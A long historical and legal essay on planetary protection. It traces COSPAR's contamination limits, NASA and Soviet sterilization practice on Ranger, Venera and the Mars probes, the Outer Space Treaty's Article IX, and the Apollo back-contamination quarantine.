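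Engineers could measure some of the other factors. General Electric put known quantities of microbes into three types of rocket engine, carried out 22 test firings and counted the survivors. NASA's researchers fired tiny particles at contaminated pieces of spacecraft material to see whether micrometeoroids would knock living cells loose. The initial number of microbes on a spacecraft was hard to measure, however, because those sealed inside materials or between joined surfaces are difficult to sample. Estimates for a capsule like Viking's ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, which changed the required baking time by more than 20 hours.

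Charles Craven and Robert Wolfson, who analysed a robotic Mars mission for NASA, handled such ranges by entering a spread of possible values for each source of contamination, with a probability for each value. They then calculated the chance that a few microbes, or a great many, would survive on Mars. They reasoned that average inputs would hide the worst outcomes, while combining worst-case inputs would describe something that almost never happens.

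Their method helps with another flaw in the simple formula, which treats each microbe's chance of growing as independent of the others. Much of the uncertainty about growth is about Mars itself. If Mars has nowhere microbes can grow, a million are no more dangerous than one, but if it has many suitable places, a handful may be enough to contaminate it. A spread of values can represent both possibilities, though someone still has to estimate how likely each one is.

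### Did heat sterilization set the limit?

In the directive that Cowing posted in September 2026, Isaacman wrote that COSPAR's threshold was "simply based on the limits of dry-heat sterilization technology". Some evidence from NASA supports this. At a sterilization conference that the agency's bioscience office held in July 1962, Jaffe circulated a report estimating that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to no lower than 1 in 10,000. The participants adopted that figure as a desirable goal for planetary flights, two years before COSPAR chose the same number.

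The 1964 and 1965 documents give a different derivation. The Florence panel calculated its figure from acceptable risk, and Sagan and Coleman's equation contains no term for heat or any other method of sterilization.

Nor does dry heat have a natural stopping point at 1 in 10,000. The standard assumption, which the *Critique* sets out, is that baking at a fixed temperature kills the same fraction of microbes in each equal stretch of time:

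Expected survivors = initial microbes × 10^(−t/D)

Here t is the baking time and D is the time needed to kill 90% of the microbes. A lander that starts with 100,000 microbes reaches a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single survivor after nine intervals of length D, and a tenth lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000. The *Critique* gives the extreme hypothetical example of a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil, containing about 2 trillion spores. Fifteen intervals would meet the paper's looser limit for 30 landings. In practice, the use of heat was limited by the damage long baking does to equipment and by doubt about whether the formula still holds when the expected number of survivors is far below one.

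The *Critique* made the opposite complaint to Isaacman's. It objected that adopting any number "without regard as to how it will be implemented" had little practical value, and that the standard and the baking procedure no longer matched. This suggests that the limit did not simply record what the ovens could do.

In its 1962 study, the Space Science Board had already recommended 1 in 10,000 for a limit that had nothing to do with heat, the highest acceptable chance that an unsterilized flyby spacecraft would hit its target.

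Both influences were probably at work in Florence. The inputs were so uncertain that the panel could have defended a limit ten times higher or lower, and 1 in 10,000 was a round number that NASA had already judged achievable. One panel member, Lawrence Hall, came from the NASA office that had held the 1962 conference. No document shows that he or anyone else steered the panel towards the figure, but it would be surprising if nobody had it in mind. Isaacman's claim therefore fits NASA's 1962 goal fairly well, but the word "simply" is wrong for COSPAR's limit because it leaves out the reasoning that the panel recorded.

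The directive also describes the original threshold as a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and proliferate there. The 1964 limit was instead on the chance of having a single living organism aboard. Sagan and Coleman estimated that 1 in 100 released organisms would take hold. By that estimate, a lander that just met the 1964 limit had at most a 1 in 1 million chance of contaminating Mars, and the limit that Isaacman calls original would allow a hundred times the risk that COSPAR did. The two limits are equal only if every organism aboard gets out and grows, which is close to what Jaffe assumed in 1962.

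## What the United States and the Soviet Union did in practice, 1959 to 1974

Before COSPAR adopted its numerical limits in 1964, NASA had tried to sterilize its Ranger Moon probes and then relaxed the requirement. Silverstein ordered sterilization in October 1959, too late for engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to design the 326-kilogram craft around it. They were soon using phrases such as "sterilize to the extent feasible" in their letters. NASA headquarters answered in December 1960 that no mission would fly until it had an adequate sterilization plan.

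### Ranger and the blame for heat

JPL's plan, which NASA approved in June 1961, used heat to sterilize the insides of components and gas to sterilize the outside of the finished craft. Workers baked components at 125°C for 24 hours. More heat often ruined electronics, and less left some organisms alive. George Hobby, the JPL biologist who directed the work, estimated that about 85% of the electronic components and 90% of the others would survive the treatment.

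Technicians began assembling each spacecraft eight or nine months before launch, then tested it, took it apart and repaired it many times, which gave microbes plenty of chances to return. They cleaned it with alcohol and, shortly before launch, sealed it in the rocket's nose cone and exposed it to ethylene oxide gas for 11 hours. If a late fault forced them to break the seal, they would have to repeat the gas treatment and might miss the launch window. According to NASA's history of planetary protection, the project manager, Jim Burke, ranked reliability first and sterilization fourteenth among 16 competing requirements.

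The first five Rangers failed. Ranger 1 entered too low an orbit in August 1961, and Ranger 2 failed at launch that November. In 1962, Ranger 3 missed the Moon by 23,000 miles, Ranger 4 crashed on the far side without sending pictures, and Ranger 5 lost power and also missed. Officials and journalists blamed sterilization for at least some of these losses.

NASA opened formal investigations on 30 October 1962 and released its findings a month later. According to The Space Review, investigators mainly recommended simpler management and goals closer to the needs of Apollo, the programme to land astronauts on the Moon. *Ranger 5*, a short online history of that flight, reports that the review boards found design faults and thought heat sterilization might also be causing problems.

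Heat was probably not the main cause of the Ranger failures. JPL used the full heat and gas treatment on Rangers 3, 4 and 5, so it doesn't explain the loss of Rangers 1 and 2. Ranger 6 also failed, in early 1964, more than a year after NASA had told JPL to stop baking components. In *Planetary Protection, Parts, and Perception*, Pugel (2022) concluded that most of the Ranger failures had nothing to do with sterilization, which leaves open the possibility that baking weakened some parts. She interviewed long-serving NASA engineers and found that many still believed sterilization had ruined past missions. She traced this belief, which she calls a myth, to Ranger. The belief still makes engineers reluctant to design spacecraft that must be sterilized whole.

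### NASA relaxes the rules for the Moon

By November 1962, NASA had directed JPL to stop baking Ranger's components, although it had no proof that heat had caused Ranger's failures. It later dropped the gas treatment too. The change became official on 9 September 1963, when NASA issued a policy that aimed only to protect the Moon from "widespread or excessive contamination" until scientists knew enough about it.

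NASA's general policy had been to sterilize probes to both the Moon and the planets as far as technically feasible. In July 1962 a working group of biologists at a National Academy of Sciences summer study judged contamination of the Moon less serious than contamination of the planets, though it wanted to keep lunar contamination to a feasible minimum. President Kennedy had also committed the country to landing astronauts on the Moon, and they would bring microbes with them however clean the earlier probes had been. After the summer study, the Space Science Board adopted separate policies for the Moon and Mars.

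But CETEX had concluded in 1958 that Earth microbes could not grow on the Moon, so the main scientific argument for leniency was four years old when NASA acted on it. Since then, NASA had had a run of expensive failures and taken on a deadline for Apollo. The 1963 policy was therefore the first loosening of planetary protection under engineering pressure. That pressure seems to explain why NASA relaxed the rules when it did, but the agency seems to have limited the change on scientific grounds, since it kept its sterilization requirements for planetary missions.

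NASA also kept counting microbes on lunar spacecraft. It estimated that the lander Surveyor 2 carried about 40 times as many as Surveyor 1 or 3, and traced the excess to a dirty cover used on the way to the launch pad. Outsiders could not check Soviet spacecraft in this way.

### Soviet assurances and secrecy on both sides

The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959, and the third stage of its rocket followed half an hour later. The Soviets said they had decontaminated the probe. They also claimed to have landed marker plaques safely. Lederberg pointed out that a landing gentle enough to preserve the plaques would probably not have killed any microbes aboard.

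That November, at a centennial celebration of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Carl Sagan questioned G. F. Gause of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, who assured him that mission staff had sterilized both the instrument package and the rocket stage. When Sagan pressed for details, Gause claimed to know only what the newspaper *Izvestia* had printed, and said that any graduate student in microbiology would know the methods. He also compared the procedures to a drug company's trade secrets. Sagan believed Gause knew far more than he was telling.

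The Americans were guarded too. When Lederberg asked permission in 1959 to send WESTEX's minutes to a Soviet academician he knew, the Space Science Board's executive director advised strongly against it. Much of the research at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratories, which helped NASA develop gas sterilization, was secret because the laboratories also worked on biological weapons.

Public statements from both sides were more encouraging. Time's *Space*, reporting on a NASA conference at JPL, said that both American and Soviet scientists planned to clean future planetary probes thoroughly. Checking whether they did so would require treatment temperatures, exposure times and microbe counts from the spacecraft that flew.

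### What a trajectory could reveal

Nobody outside the Soviet programme could inspect its spacecraft, but radio astronomers could track them. Tracking gave outsiders some evidence about accidental impacts, though none about living organisms aboard.

The risk of an accidental impact depended heavily on how a mission delivered its lander. The lander travelled in a capsule attached to a larger craft, called the bus, whose interior engineers usually left unsterilized. Planners could aim both at the planet, release the capsule, and then fire the bus's engine to steer it away, but if the engine or the radio link failed, the bus would hit the planet. In a safer but more complicated and expensive method, called trajectory biasing, planners aimed both to miss the planet, and the capsule used its own small engine to reach it.

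Soviet planners chose to steer the bus away. American analysts thought this could meet COSPAR's limit on accidental impacts, 3 in 100,000, if the bus carried a backup rocket that fired automatically unless controllers on Earth cancelled it. According to NASA's history, the Soviet craft had no such rocket. No planetary spacecraft of the 1960s was anywhere near reliable enough to meet the limit without one. A mission that aimed an unsterilized bus with no backup rocket at a planet was therefore very unlikely to comply, however thoroughly technicians had cleaned the capsule.

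The two countries also left different margins on flybys. Soviet planners intended Venera 2 to pass 40,000 kilometres from Venus, and it may have come within 24,000. The Americans initially set Mariner 4 on a course that would pass at least 600,000 kilometres from Mars.

### Venera 3 at Venus

Venera 3, which Western writers called Venus 3, left Earth on 16 November 1965 with a capsule for the surface of Venus. Controllers lost contact before the last scheduled radio session. American scientists assumed that the bus carrying the capsule never steered away, and concluded that both crashed into Venus on 1 March 1966. The Soviets said they had sterilized the capsule but made no such claim for the bus. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell accused them of endangering the future biological study of Venus.

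Schalkowsky (1966), in *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, tried to work out for NASA how much damage the flight might have done. He noted that the Soviets had announced the sterilization only afterwards and without quantitative data, so some people doubted that it had happened at all. He considered only contamination of the atmosphere, because Venera 3 had apparently come down near the equator, where the surface was thought too hot for Earth microbes. His upper estimate was:

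(1 + 0.5) × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0015

The 1 stands for the bus, because he treated its entry into the atmosphere as certain. The 0.5 is the chance that the bus had recontaminated the capsule, since he assumed the Soviets had put no sterile barrier between them. He then allowed a 1 in 100 chance that living microbes would come off in the atmosphere and a 1 in 10 chance that they would grow there.

The result is low mainly because Schalkowsky thought microbes were unlikely to escape and grow on Venus. Soviet precautions hardly lowered it. He allowed up to a 1 in 10 chance that an organism had survived sterilization of the capsule, but left that figure out because the bus mattered so much more. Whether the Soviet claim about the capsule was true therefore made little difference to his upper estimate.

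By this estimate, Venera 3 alone had exceeded the 1 in 1,000 limit, which NASA meant to cover a whole programme of 100 missions. Even if the bus had missed Venus and only the capsule had entered, 100 similar flights would still have exceeded the limit. Schalkowsky concluded that the Soviet procedures were inconsistent with NASA's goals, but that Venera 3 probably hadn't contaminated Venus and that future precautions were still worthwhile.

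Later research makes harm look even less likely. *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2024) reported the Panel's finding that the clouds of Venus are orders of magnitude too dry and too acidic for any known Earth organism. Nobody knew this in 1966, so the outcome was lucky.

### The 1967 argument in *Science*

American suspicions about Mars centred on Zond 2, which the Soviets launched on 30 November 1964. Jodrell Bank, Lovell's observatory in England, tracked the probe until at least mid-February 1965 and found that it seemed likely to hit Mars. The Soviet scientist M. V. Keldysh told Lovell that it would miss by 1,500 kilometres, which was within the margin of error of Jodrell Bank's calculation.

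Bruce Murray and his co-authors, Merton Davies and Phillip Eckman, thought that Zond 2 had very probably hit Mars. Its route minimized its speed relative to the planet on arrival, which would help a capsule land through the thin atmosphere. Soviet statements also indicated that it was the same type of craft as Venera 3. Drawing conclusions about one craft from the other seemed reasonable because the Soviets reused designs and flight plans, as *The Soviet planetary missions* (1966), a RAND Corporation paper, had described. If Zond 2 was the same type of craft, the 1,500-kilometre miss might apply only to the bus, with a capsule on its way to the surface.

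Radio tracking gave a fair idea of Zond 2's path but a misleading one of its purpose, and the inference about a capsule was wrong. Drew Ex Machina's *The Mysterious Mission of Zond 2 to Mars* (2021) reports that Soviet archives have since shown that the craft carried out neither a landing mission nor a photographic flyby, and that reaching Mars was not its main objective. This doesn't prove that the spacecraft missed Mars, but it removes the main reason for thinking that the Soviets had aimed a capsule at it.

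In *Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Murray and his colleagues compared contamination with fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests. They argued that each country's precautions made sense only in light of what others were doing, and that no American sacrifice could reduce the risk below the level the Soviets had already created. They wanted every effort made to obtain details of the trajectories and sterilization of Zond 2 and Venera 3, so that scientists could estimate how many living microbes had reached each planet. They thought that if the Soviets would not supply these details, the United States should give its engineers more freedom in delivering landers and accept sterilization by gas and other methods besides heat where necessary.

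Their plan to tie American contamination to a fraction of the Soviet total had a serious weakness, because nobody knew that total without the missing details. They had also overestimated what their evidence showed about Zond 2, and that mistake would have contributed to lower American standards.

Still, the complaint about secrecy was fair. At a COSPAR meeting in Prague in 1969, Richard Porter of the Space Science Board objected that the Soviet Union had not said how extensive its sterilization programme was. He warned that American policy might need review if Soviet craft landed on Mars with only the precautions used at Venus.

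### Mars 2, Mars 3 and Mars 6

Two Soviet landers reached the surface of Mars in 1971. Mars 2 crashed in November, and Mars 3 landed in December but stopped transmitting within seconds. At a COSPAR panel meeting in Madrid in May 1972, the Soviet scientist V. I. Vashkov finally described how his colleagues had sterilized their Mars craft. Lawrence Hall, NASA's planetary quarantine officer, wrote an account of the talk and thought Vashkov answered questions frankly.

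According to Vashkov, workers sterilized individual parts with heat or radiation, cleaned them carefully, and assembled the lander in a cleanroom under ultraviolet light. They then exposed the whole lander to a mixture of methyl bromide and ethylene oxide for six hours at 50°C. A plastic bag containing a little of the gas protected the lander until it had left Earth's atmosphere. To test the method, they took many samples from a model of the spacecraft and checked them for microbes.

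JPL had used a similar procedure on Ranger, treating parts individually, assembling them in clean conditions and then applying gas. In both procedures, the gas could not reliably reach inside components or even into the threads of installed screws, so sterilization there depended entirely on the earlier treatment of each part. A crash like that of Mars 2 could break components open and release any surviving microbes.

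Vashkov gave no temperature or duration for the heat treatment. NASA's history gives the radiation dose as 2.5 millirads, far less than a person receives from natural background radiation in a year. The intended unit was probably megarads, a billion times larger, since 2.5 megarads is a standard dose for sterilizing medical supplies. There is also some doubt about which spacecraft Vashkov was describing. The title of Hall's memo refers to "Mars 1 and 2", but Mars 1 was a flyby craft from 1962, so the spacecraft may have been the two landers of 1971.

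Several Soviet papers from 1970 and 1971 supported Vashkov's description and made Hall more confident. One reported experiments on diodes, capacitors, relays and other electronic parts. A. A. Imshenetskii, the microbiologist COSPAR had named to its 1964 panel, wrote another with a colleague. It described how lower temperatures and longer exposures could sterilize a spacecraft, a conclusion NASA had also reached.

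The 1972 account is only indirect evidence about Mars 6, because the Soviets launched that spacecraft in August 1973, more than a year after the Madrid meeting. They may well have used the same procedure for it. They lost contact with Mars 6 in March 1974, just before its expected landing.

### How far the Soviets complied

This record can be read as sincere adherence by different methods. COSPAR had let engineers decide how to meet its limits, so using gas and radiation was not in itself a violation. The Soviet scientists had also done real laboratory work, which they would hardly have needed if they had only wanted to sound reassuring.

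On a more sceptical reading, the Soviets made claims nobody could test. They usually described their precautions after a flight, and the published papers that matched Vashkov's account came from the same programme, so their agreement makes it more believable but doesn't independently confirm it. Even if every detail was true, tests on a model don't show that the landers that flew had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism.

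Soviet engineers probably did sterilize their Mars landers to some degree, but nobody outside the programme could tell whether they met COSPAR's limit. They very likely fell short on accidental impacts, at least with Venera 3.

The voluntary limits influenced both countries even without inspections, since both worked on sterilization methods. But neither government had to prove that it had complied, and this weakened the case for strict rules even where nobody had established a breach. Murray and his colleagues could base their argument for cheaper American methods on Soviet silence and a mistaken reading of one flight. Soviet secrecy also limited the scope of risk models. Steg and Cornell counted only American missions in their model of sterilization decisions for landers because they had to assume a lack of information from the Soviet Union.

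Despite the suspicion, NASA kept using heat to sterilize planetary spacecraft, and it baked its Viking landers whole before sending them to Mars in 1975. With oven records and microbe counts from the flight hardware, the Americans could have answered many of their questions without sending inspectors into a rocket factory, though they would still have had to trust whoever supplied the data. COSPAR still relies on that kind of trust, since the responsible national or international authority certifies each mission's compliance.

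## The Outer Space Treaty and the voluntary standing of COSPAR's rules, 1963 to 2026

The Outer Space Treaty entered into force in October 1967, while American scientists were still arguing about Venera 3 and Zond 2. It gave every party a legal duty to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but it set no numerical limits and did not mention COSPAR or its limit of 1 in 10,000. COSPAR's detailed limits have remained legally non-binding ever since.

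### From a declaration to Article IX

The United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space on 13 December 1963. Under its sixth paragraph, states were to act with due regard for each other's interests and to consult before any experiment that might interfere harmfully with others' peaceful activities. An earlier Soviet draft would have required "prior discussion and agreement", which would have let one power block the other's experiments. The final text required only consultation. Mineiro (2010), in *Article IX's Principle of Due Regard and International Consultations*, links the wording to concern about West Ford, the American experiment with orbiting copper needles.

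The declaration was not a treaty and did not mention contamination. Dembling and Arons (1967), both lawyers at NASA, described it in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding through practice.

A United Nations subcommittee negotiated the treaty in Geneva and New York between July and September 1966, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Article IX repeated the 1963 duties of due regard and consultation and added a sentence on contamination. States must explore celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and must avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. "Where necessary", they must "adopt appropriate measures for this purpose". The negotiators wrote a general duty rather than copying COSPAR's existing numerical limits,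 so scientists could later revise the numbers without reopening the treaty.

According to Dembling and Arons, the United States wanted the treaty to require each state to report promptly on its activities on celestial bodies, while the Soviet Union wanted reporting to be voluntary. Under the compromise in Article XI, states agree to inform others "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". This wording made it hard to call Soviet silence about sterilization a breach. Dembling and Arons thought the duty to consult under Article IX implied a duty to report potentially harmful experiments, but a state would first have to conclude that its own experiment might do harm. Article XII lets states visit each other's stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it doesn't cover cleanrooms on Earth.

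Article VI makes governments internationally responsible for space missions flown by their companies. It was a compromise between the Soviet government, which had wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies too. A company may fly, but its government must provide "authorization and continuing supervision", usually through licences. A government therefore cannot excuse harmful contamination by saying that a private firm caused it.

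### What counts as harmful

The treaty defines neither "harmful" nor "contamination", and American officials did little to clarify either term when they presented the treaty to the Senate. Ambassador Arthur Goldberg told senators in 1967 that the United States had long tried to keep experiments in space from contaminating Earth's atmosphere. The Senate committee, in a summary quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, referred instead to contamination of outer space and celestial bodies.

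On the narrowest reading, contamination is harmful only if it interferes with other states' current or planned activities. A country whose lander spread microbes through a Martian valley would then break the treaty if another country was preparing to look for life there, but probably not if no other country was interested in the valley. The rest of Article IX supports this reading because it concerns what states owe each other, and Mineiro treats the contamination duty as one way of spelling out "due regard". But the sentence on contamination, unlike the sentences on consultation, does not mention other states' activities. It also covers changes to Earth's environment, whoever suffers from them.

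COSPAR and NASA use a broader reading, under which contamination is harmful if it spoils research. *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration* reproduces NASA's definition of planetary protection, in which the aim of forward contamination control is to protect the integrity of the search for life and the study of prebiotic chemistry. Under this reading, the valley would matter even if no other mission was on its way. Agencies' practice fits this reading well, since they clean Mars landers much more thoroughly than Moon landers. Lawyers can use such practice as evidence of what a treaty means, but the evidence is imperfect here because an agency may clean a lander for good scientific reasons without believing that the treaty requires it.

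Some writers want "harm" to include damage to the environment itself. *Toward "Safe" Chemicals and Materials on Mars* argues that, because COSPAR restricts only microbes, the chemicals and materials that missions release need attention. This slightly understates COSPAR's policy. COSPAR also asks some missions for an inventory of organic material, though the inventory doesn't limit how much they may leave behind. In *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023), a survey of experts, some participants also wanted a definition of harm that went beyond COSPAR's "life-centric view".

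The environmental reading fits the phrase "their harmful contamination" but is hard to reconcile with practice, because every lander leaves hardware behind and agencies treat this as normal. The scientific reading fits both the words and the practice better, although no international court has confirmed it. The choice may matter less for very large projects. *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (2026) points out that if one country began altering all of Mars without wider consent, others could plausibly object that it was interfering with their exploration. Even the narrower, scientific reading would then protect much of the Martian environment.

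The treaty requires states to adopt measures only "where necessary", so a state could accept that it must avoid contamination and still argue that a particular mission needs no precautions because the target would kill any microbe. The treaty does not name anyone to judge that argument, which is partly why COSPAR's policy is useful to governments. If another state complains, a state that has followed the policy can point to an international standard, while one that has departed from it must defend its own reasoning.

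The duty to avoid contamination may also not cover every activity in space. It applies to "studies" and "exploration", whereas Article IX opens by referring to the "exploration and use" of space. A company extracting ice could argue that it was using a celestial body, not exploring it. Even if that argument succeeded, the company's government would still owe other states due regard under Article IX.

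### The duty to consult

A state must consult others before going ahead with an activity that it "has reason to believe" would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful use of space. A state worried about another's plans "may request consultation", according to the treaty text in *OST Art IX* (2023), posted by the American Branch of the International Law Association. Neither provision mentions contamination. A contaminated lander would come under them only if it might interfere with another country's activities, for example by causing a false reading on an instrument that looks for life.

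Mineiro concludes that the state planning the activity has wide freedom to decide whether it has reason to expect interference. If it has reason, he argues, it must at least contact the states affected and tell them enough to protect their missions. He thinks the right to request consultation is weak, because the worried state must already know about the plan and have grounds for concern, and the other state has no explicit duty to reply. Governments can also send such requests without a treaty. The right's main value is therefore political, since a government that refuses to answer may look bad. The Space Studies Institute study noted that consultation also doesn't give anyone a veto.

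The right to request consultation could achieve little against a secretive programme. Soviet scientists did not describe how they had sterilized their 1971 Mars landers until after the landings. If the United States had made a request before the launches, it would have had to guess what was wrong.

There is no clear public case of a state formally invoking the consultation clause over contamination. Mineiro found in 2010 that no state had taken an alleged breach of the duty to consult to an international tribunal or mediation. He thought states had generally supported consultation about civilian and commercial activities, but seldom about military ones. Listner found in *The Paradox* that there was no apparent practice under Article IX in national security, despite decades of military activity in space. Governments may well have talked informally, but those talks have set no precedents for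 what "harmful" means.

### How COSPAR changes its policy

COSPAR has filled in much of what the treaty leaves open. Governments at the United Nations recognize its role but have not delegated any legal power to it. In 2017 the UN committee on outer space noted COSPAR's long-standing role in maintaining a reference standard and guiding compliance with Article IX, as COSPAR (2024) recalled in slides for a meeting in London. In guidelines adopted in 2019, the committee said only that states "should consider" appropriate safety measures against harmful contamination, drawing on existing practices.

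In mid-2026 COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection had 12 members from space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and nine scientists in independent seats. Agency members serve for as long as their agencies nominate them, while the scientists serve four years and can renew once. This gives the agencies an advantage in experience in addition to their small majority. One of the nine scientists may not be fully independent, because they work for part of the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, which builds spacecraft.

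To change the policy, the Panel reviews peer-reviewed research from outside groups or its own subcommittees and sends a recommendation to COSPAR's Bureau. If the Bureau approves, COSPAR publishes the new text in its journal, *Space Research Today*. The rules for icy worlds went through this process over about two years. The Panel left them out of its 2024 revision because it wanted full consensus first. It discussed the proposal at open meetings in London in April 2024 and Cologne in April 2025, then endorsed the text on 6 October 2025. The Bureau approved it on 7 November, and COSPAR published it in January 2026. Missions already in flight or in an advanced stage of development did not have to follow the new rules.

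Outside scientists can object to a proposal at the open meetings or in print, but the Panel can close its official sessions. Its members also wrote much of the research behind the icy-worlds change, and most of the scientists who wrote the main 2024 review sat on the Panel. Journal referees gave that work an outside check, but the same people summarized the science, drafted the rule and recommended it.

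### "Guidelines" instead of "requirements"

In 2024, COSPAR began calling its policy an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard". In the editorial accompanying the new text, COSPAR (2024) explained that it chose this wording so that nobody could describe the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX. It also replaced "requirements" with "guidelines" and stated that missions could tailor their controls if they still met the policy's objectives.

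The change removed no legal obligation, because none had existed. Coustenis, Ilyin and colleagues had already written in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021) that the policy "and its associated requirements" were not legally binding. The technical limits also stayed the same, including the spore limits for Mars landers.

The new wording may still matter in a legal dispute. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, not merely because it is sensible. A lawyer arguing that COSPAR's limits had become binding in this way would now have to explain why COSPAR says they are not mandatory.

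COSPAR also changed its advice on reporting. Its 2021 policy recommended that members send it information about their procedures and calculations. Since 2024, COSPAR has recommended that a mission first give the authority that approves it a "reasoned argument" that it has met the objectives. COSPAR still asks for a summary, but leaves detailed documents with the mission because they may contain sensitive or commercial information. According to the editorial, the new chapter was meant to make COSPAR look less like a regulator and to avoid concerns about its keeping confidential data. This probably makes agencies more comfortable, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

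NASA served on the subcommittee that drafted the rewrite and listed agreement with its own policy language among the objectives. COSPAR took most of its new definitions from NASA and ESA policies. Agencies therefore help write the international standard that they later adopt.

The January 2026 policy is still voluntary, although some of its language remains firm. COSPAR writes that all entities operating beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls" suited to the mission and its target, but it cannot enforce this.

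### From the treaty to the cleanroom

The spore limit for Mars landers shows how a voluntary limit becomes compulsory for engineers. Article IX requires the United States to avoid harmful contamination but does not mention spores. COSPAR sets the limit and a standard way to count them. NASA then writes planetary protection into its procedural requirements, which its project managers must follow. In the last step, described in *Qualification of Membrane Filtration for Planetary Protection Flight Implementation*, NASA staff use a standard laboratory test to estimate how many spores are on the hardware.

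NPR 8020.12D set NASA's planetary protection requirements when Perseverance left for Mars in 2020. A project could not launch without approval from the agency's planetary protection officer, so a team that exceeded its contamination limit risked missing its launch window. The document also extended COSPAR's influence beyond NASA. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) explains that NASA could support an outside organization's mission only if the organization showed that it followed COSPAR's policy and sent its plans to NASA's planetary protection office.

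The European Space Agency uses a set of European engineering standards, one of which covers planetary protection as a whole. Others explain how to count microbes, run a clean assembly room, or sterilize hardware with dry heat or hydrogen peroxide (COSPAR, 2024). An engineer preparing the Rosalind Franklin rover could therefore follow an existing procedure for baking parts instead of deriving one from COSPAR's policy.

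Japan's space agency, JAXA, also takes the policy as its baseline, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). At the Panel's meeting in Athens in January 2026, JAXA presented its review organization and the pre-launch review of its Phobos mission's outbound and return flights. China's agency presented its planned Mars sample return mission, Tianwen-3, at the same meeting. China has a seat on the Panel and helps write the policy, but that does not show what the Chinese programme would do if a spacecraft exceeded a limit. The American system is easier to judge from outside because NASA publishes its requirements.

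### Why agencies follow a voluntary rule

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) finds that most state space agencies follow COSPAR's policies in order to comply with Article IX. Legal duty is probably only part of the reason. Agencies depend on each other for instruments, tracking and launches, and with a common standard they do not have to negotiate cleanliness rules for every joint mission. NASA's condition for supporting outside missions also gave possible partners a practical reason to comply.

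Scientists have their own interest in clean spacecraft. If a mission with poor contamination records reported life on Mars, other researchers would first suspect that it had found microbes from Earth. This concern is strongest for missions that look for life and much weaker for missions that test a landing system or deliver cargo.

Agencies also pay for most planetary missions, so they can refuse to fund or launch a project that ignores their rules. This gives a project manager much more reason to fear the agency than COSPAR.

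Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) call the guidelines "globally supported" in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*. They are members and leaders of the Panel, so their assessment is not independent, but the number of participating agencies supports their claim.

### Does the policy have any force?

COSPAR cannot make anyone comply with its policy. It cannot inspect a spacecraft, stop a launch or punish a state, and it reviews individual missions only on request. Space agencies can make the policy binding through their own rules. This works for engineers at NASA or ESA because the agency that sets the limit also controls the budget and the launch.

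COSPAR's rules are much weaker when an agency wants a different rule. In 2020 NASA placed most of the Moon in a more lenient category than COSPAR did, and in September 2026 Isaacman issued a directive to return to probability limits. COSPAR could not have prevented either decision. Another government that believed such a change would cause harmful contamination would have to complain under Article IX, whose central terms nobody has defined.

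A binding agreement would not easily solve this. Some experts in *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* doubted that many countries would submit to oversight by a COSPAR panel, and others expected the same resistance to a UN agency. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty would need acceptance from at least 60 of its 118 parties and would bind only those that accepted it. By contrast, COSPAR's Bureau approved the icy-worlds rules a month after the Panel endorsed them. Fixed treaty limits might also have preserved the Florence panel's mistaken estimate of how many missions would fly.

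COSPAR's voluntary system has worked best where its members already wanted much the same thing, as government agencies exploring Mars for science mostly have. A company that needs no agency's money or equipment is not bound by the agencies' internal rules, and its government must decide under Article VI whether to make COSPAR's limits a condition of the company's licence.

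## The Apollo quarantine and the rules for samples returned to Earth, 1964 to 2026

When the Outer Space Treaty entered into force in October 1967, NASA had just finished building a laboratory in Houston to contain any lunar microbes. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), the Space Science Board warned about returned samples in 1960 and recommended quarantining astronauts in 1962, but NASA paid little attention. In February 1964, its engineers proposed only a clean room, about ten feet square, for opening boxes of rock. In early July, they settled on a much larger building but still had no plan for quarantine, according to a National Academies chronology.

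The Board held a conference on the danger later that month. Representatives of the Department of Agriculture, the Army, the National Institutes of Health and NASA concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon. They feared disease and also an organism that might outgrow life on Earth, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that the scientists expected any quarantine to fail eventually. They hoped it would hold microbes back long enough for researchers to develop a countermeasure.

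### The committee and the laboratory

The US Public Health Service had legal authority to keep communicable diseases out of the country. In 1965 one of its senior officials, James Goddard, warned that immigration staff would not admit the returning astronauts unless NASA changed its recovery plans. In March 1966, NASA and the regulators set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which also included the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences.

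The regulators insisted on removing the word "advisory" from the committee's title. But in August 1967 they agreed to take no action affecting the lunar programme without the committee's unanimous recommendation, which NASA could block because it had a seat. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before compromising containment, unless the safety of the mission required otherwise.

Congress wanted to know how likely the danger was. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, testified in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was 1 in 100 million. At a later hearing he said 1 in a billion, and he attributed both figures to biologists. Assuming such an organism would have killed all of the roughly 3.4 billion people then alive, the first figure implies 34 expected deaths and the second about three. Nobody had data to support one figure over the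 other. Congress approved $8.1 million for construction.

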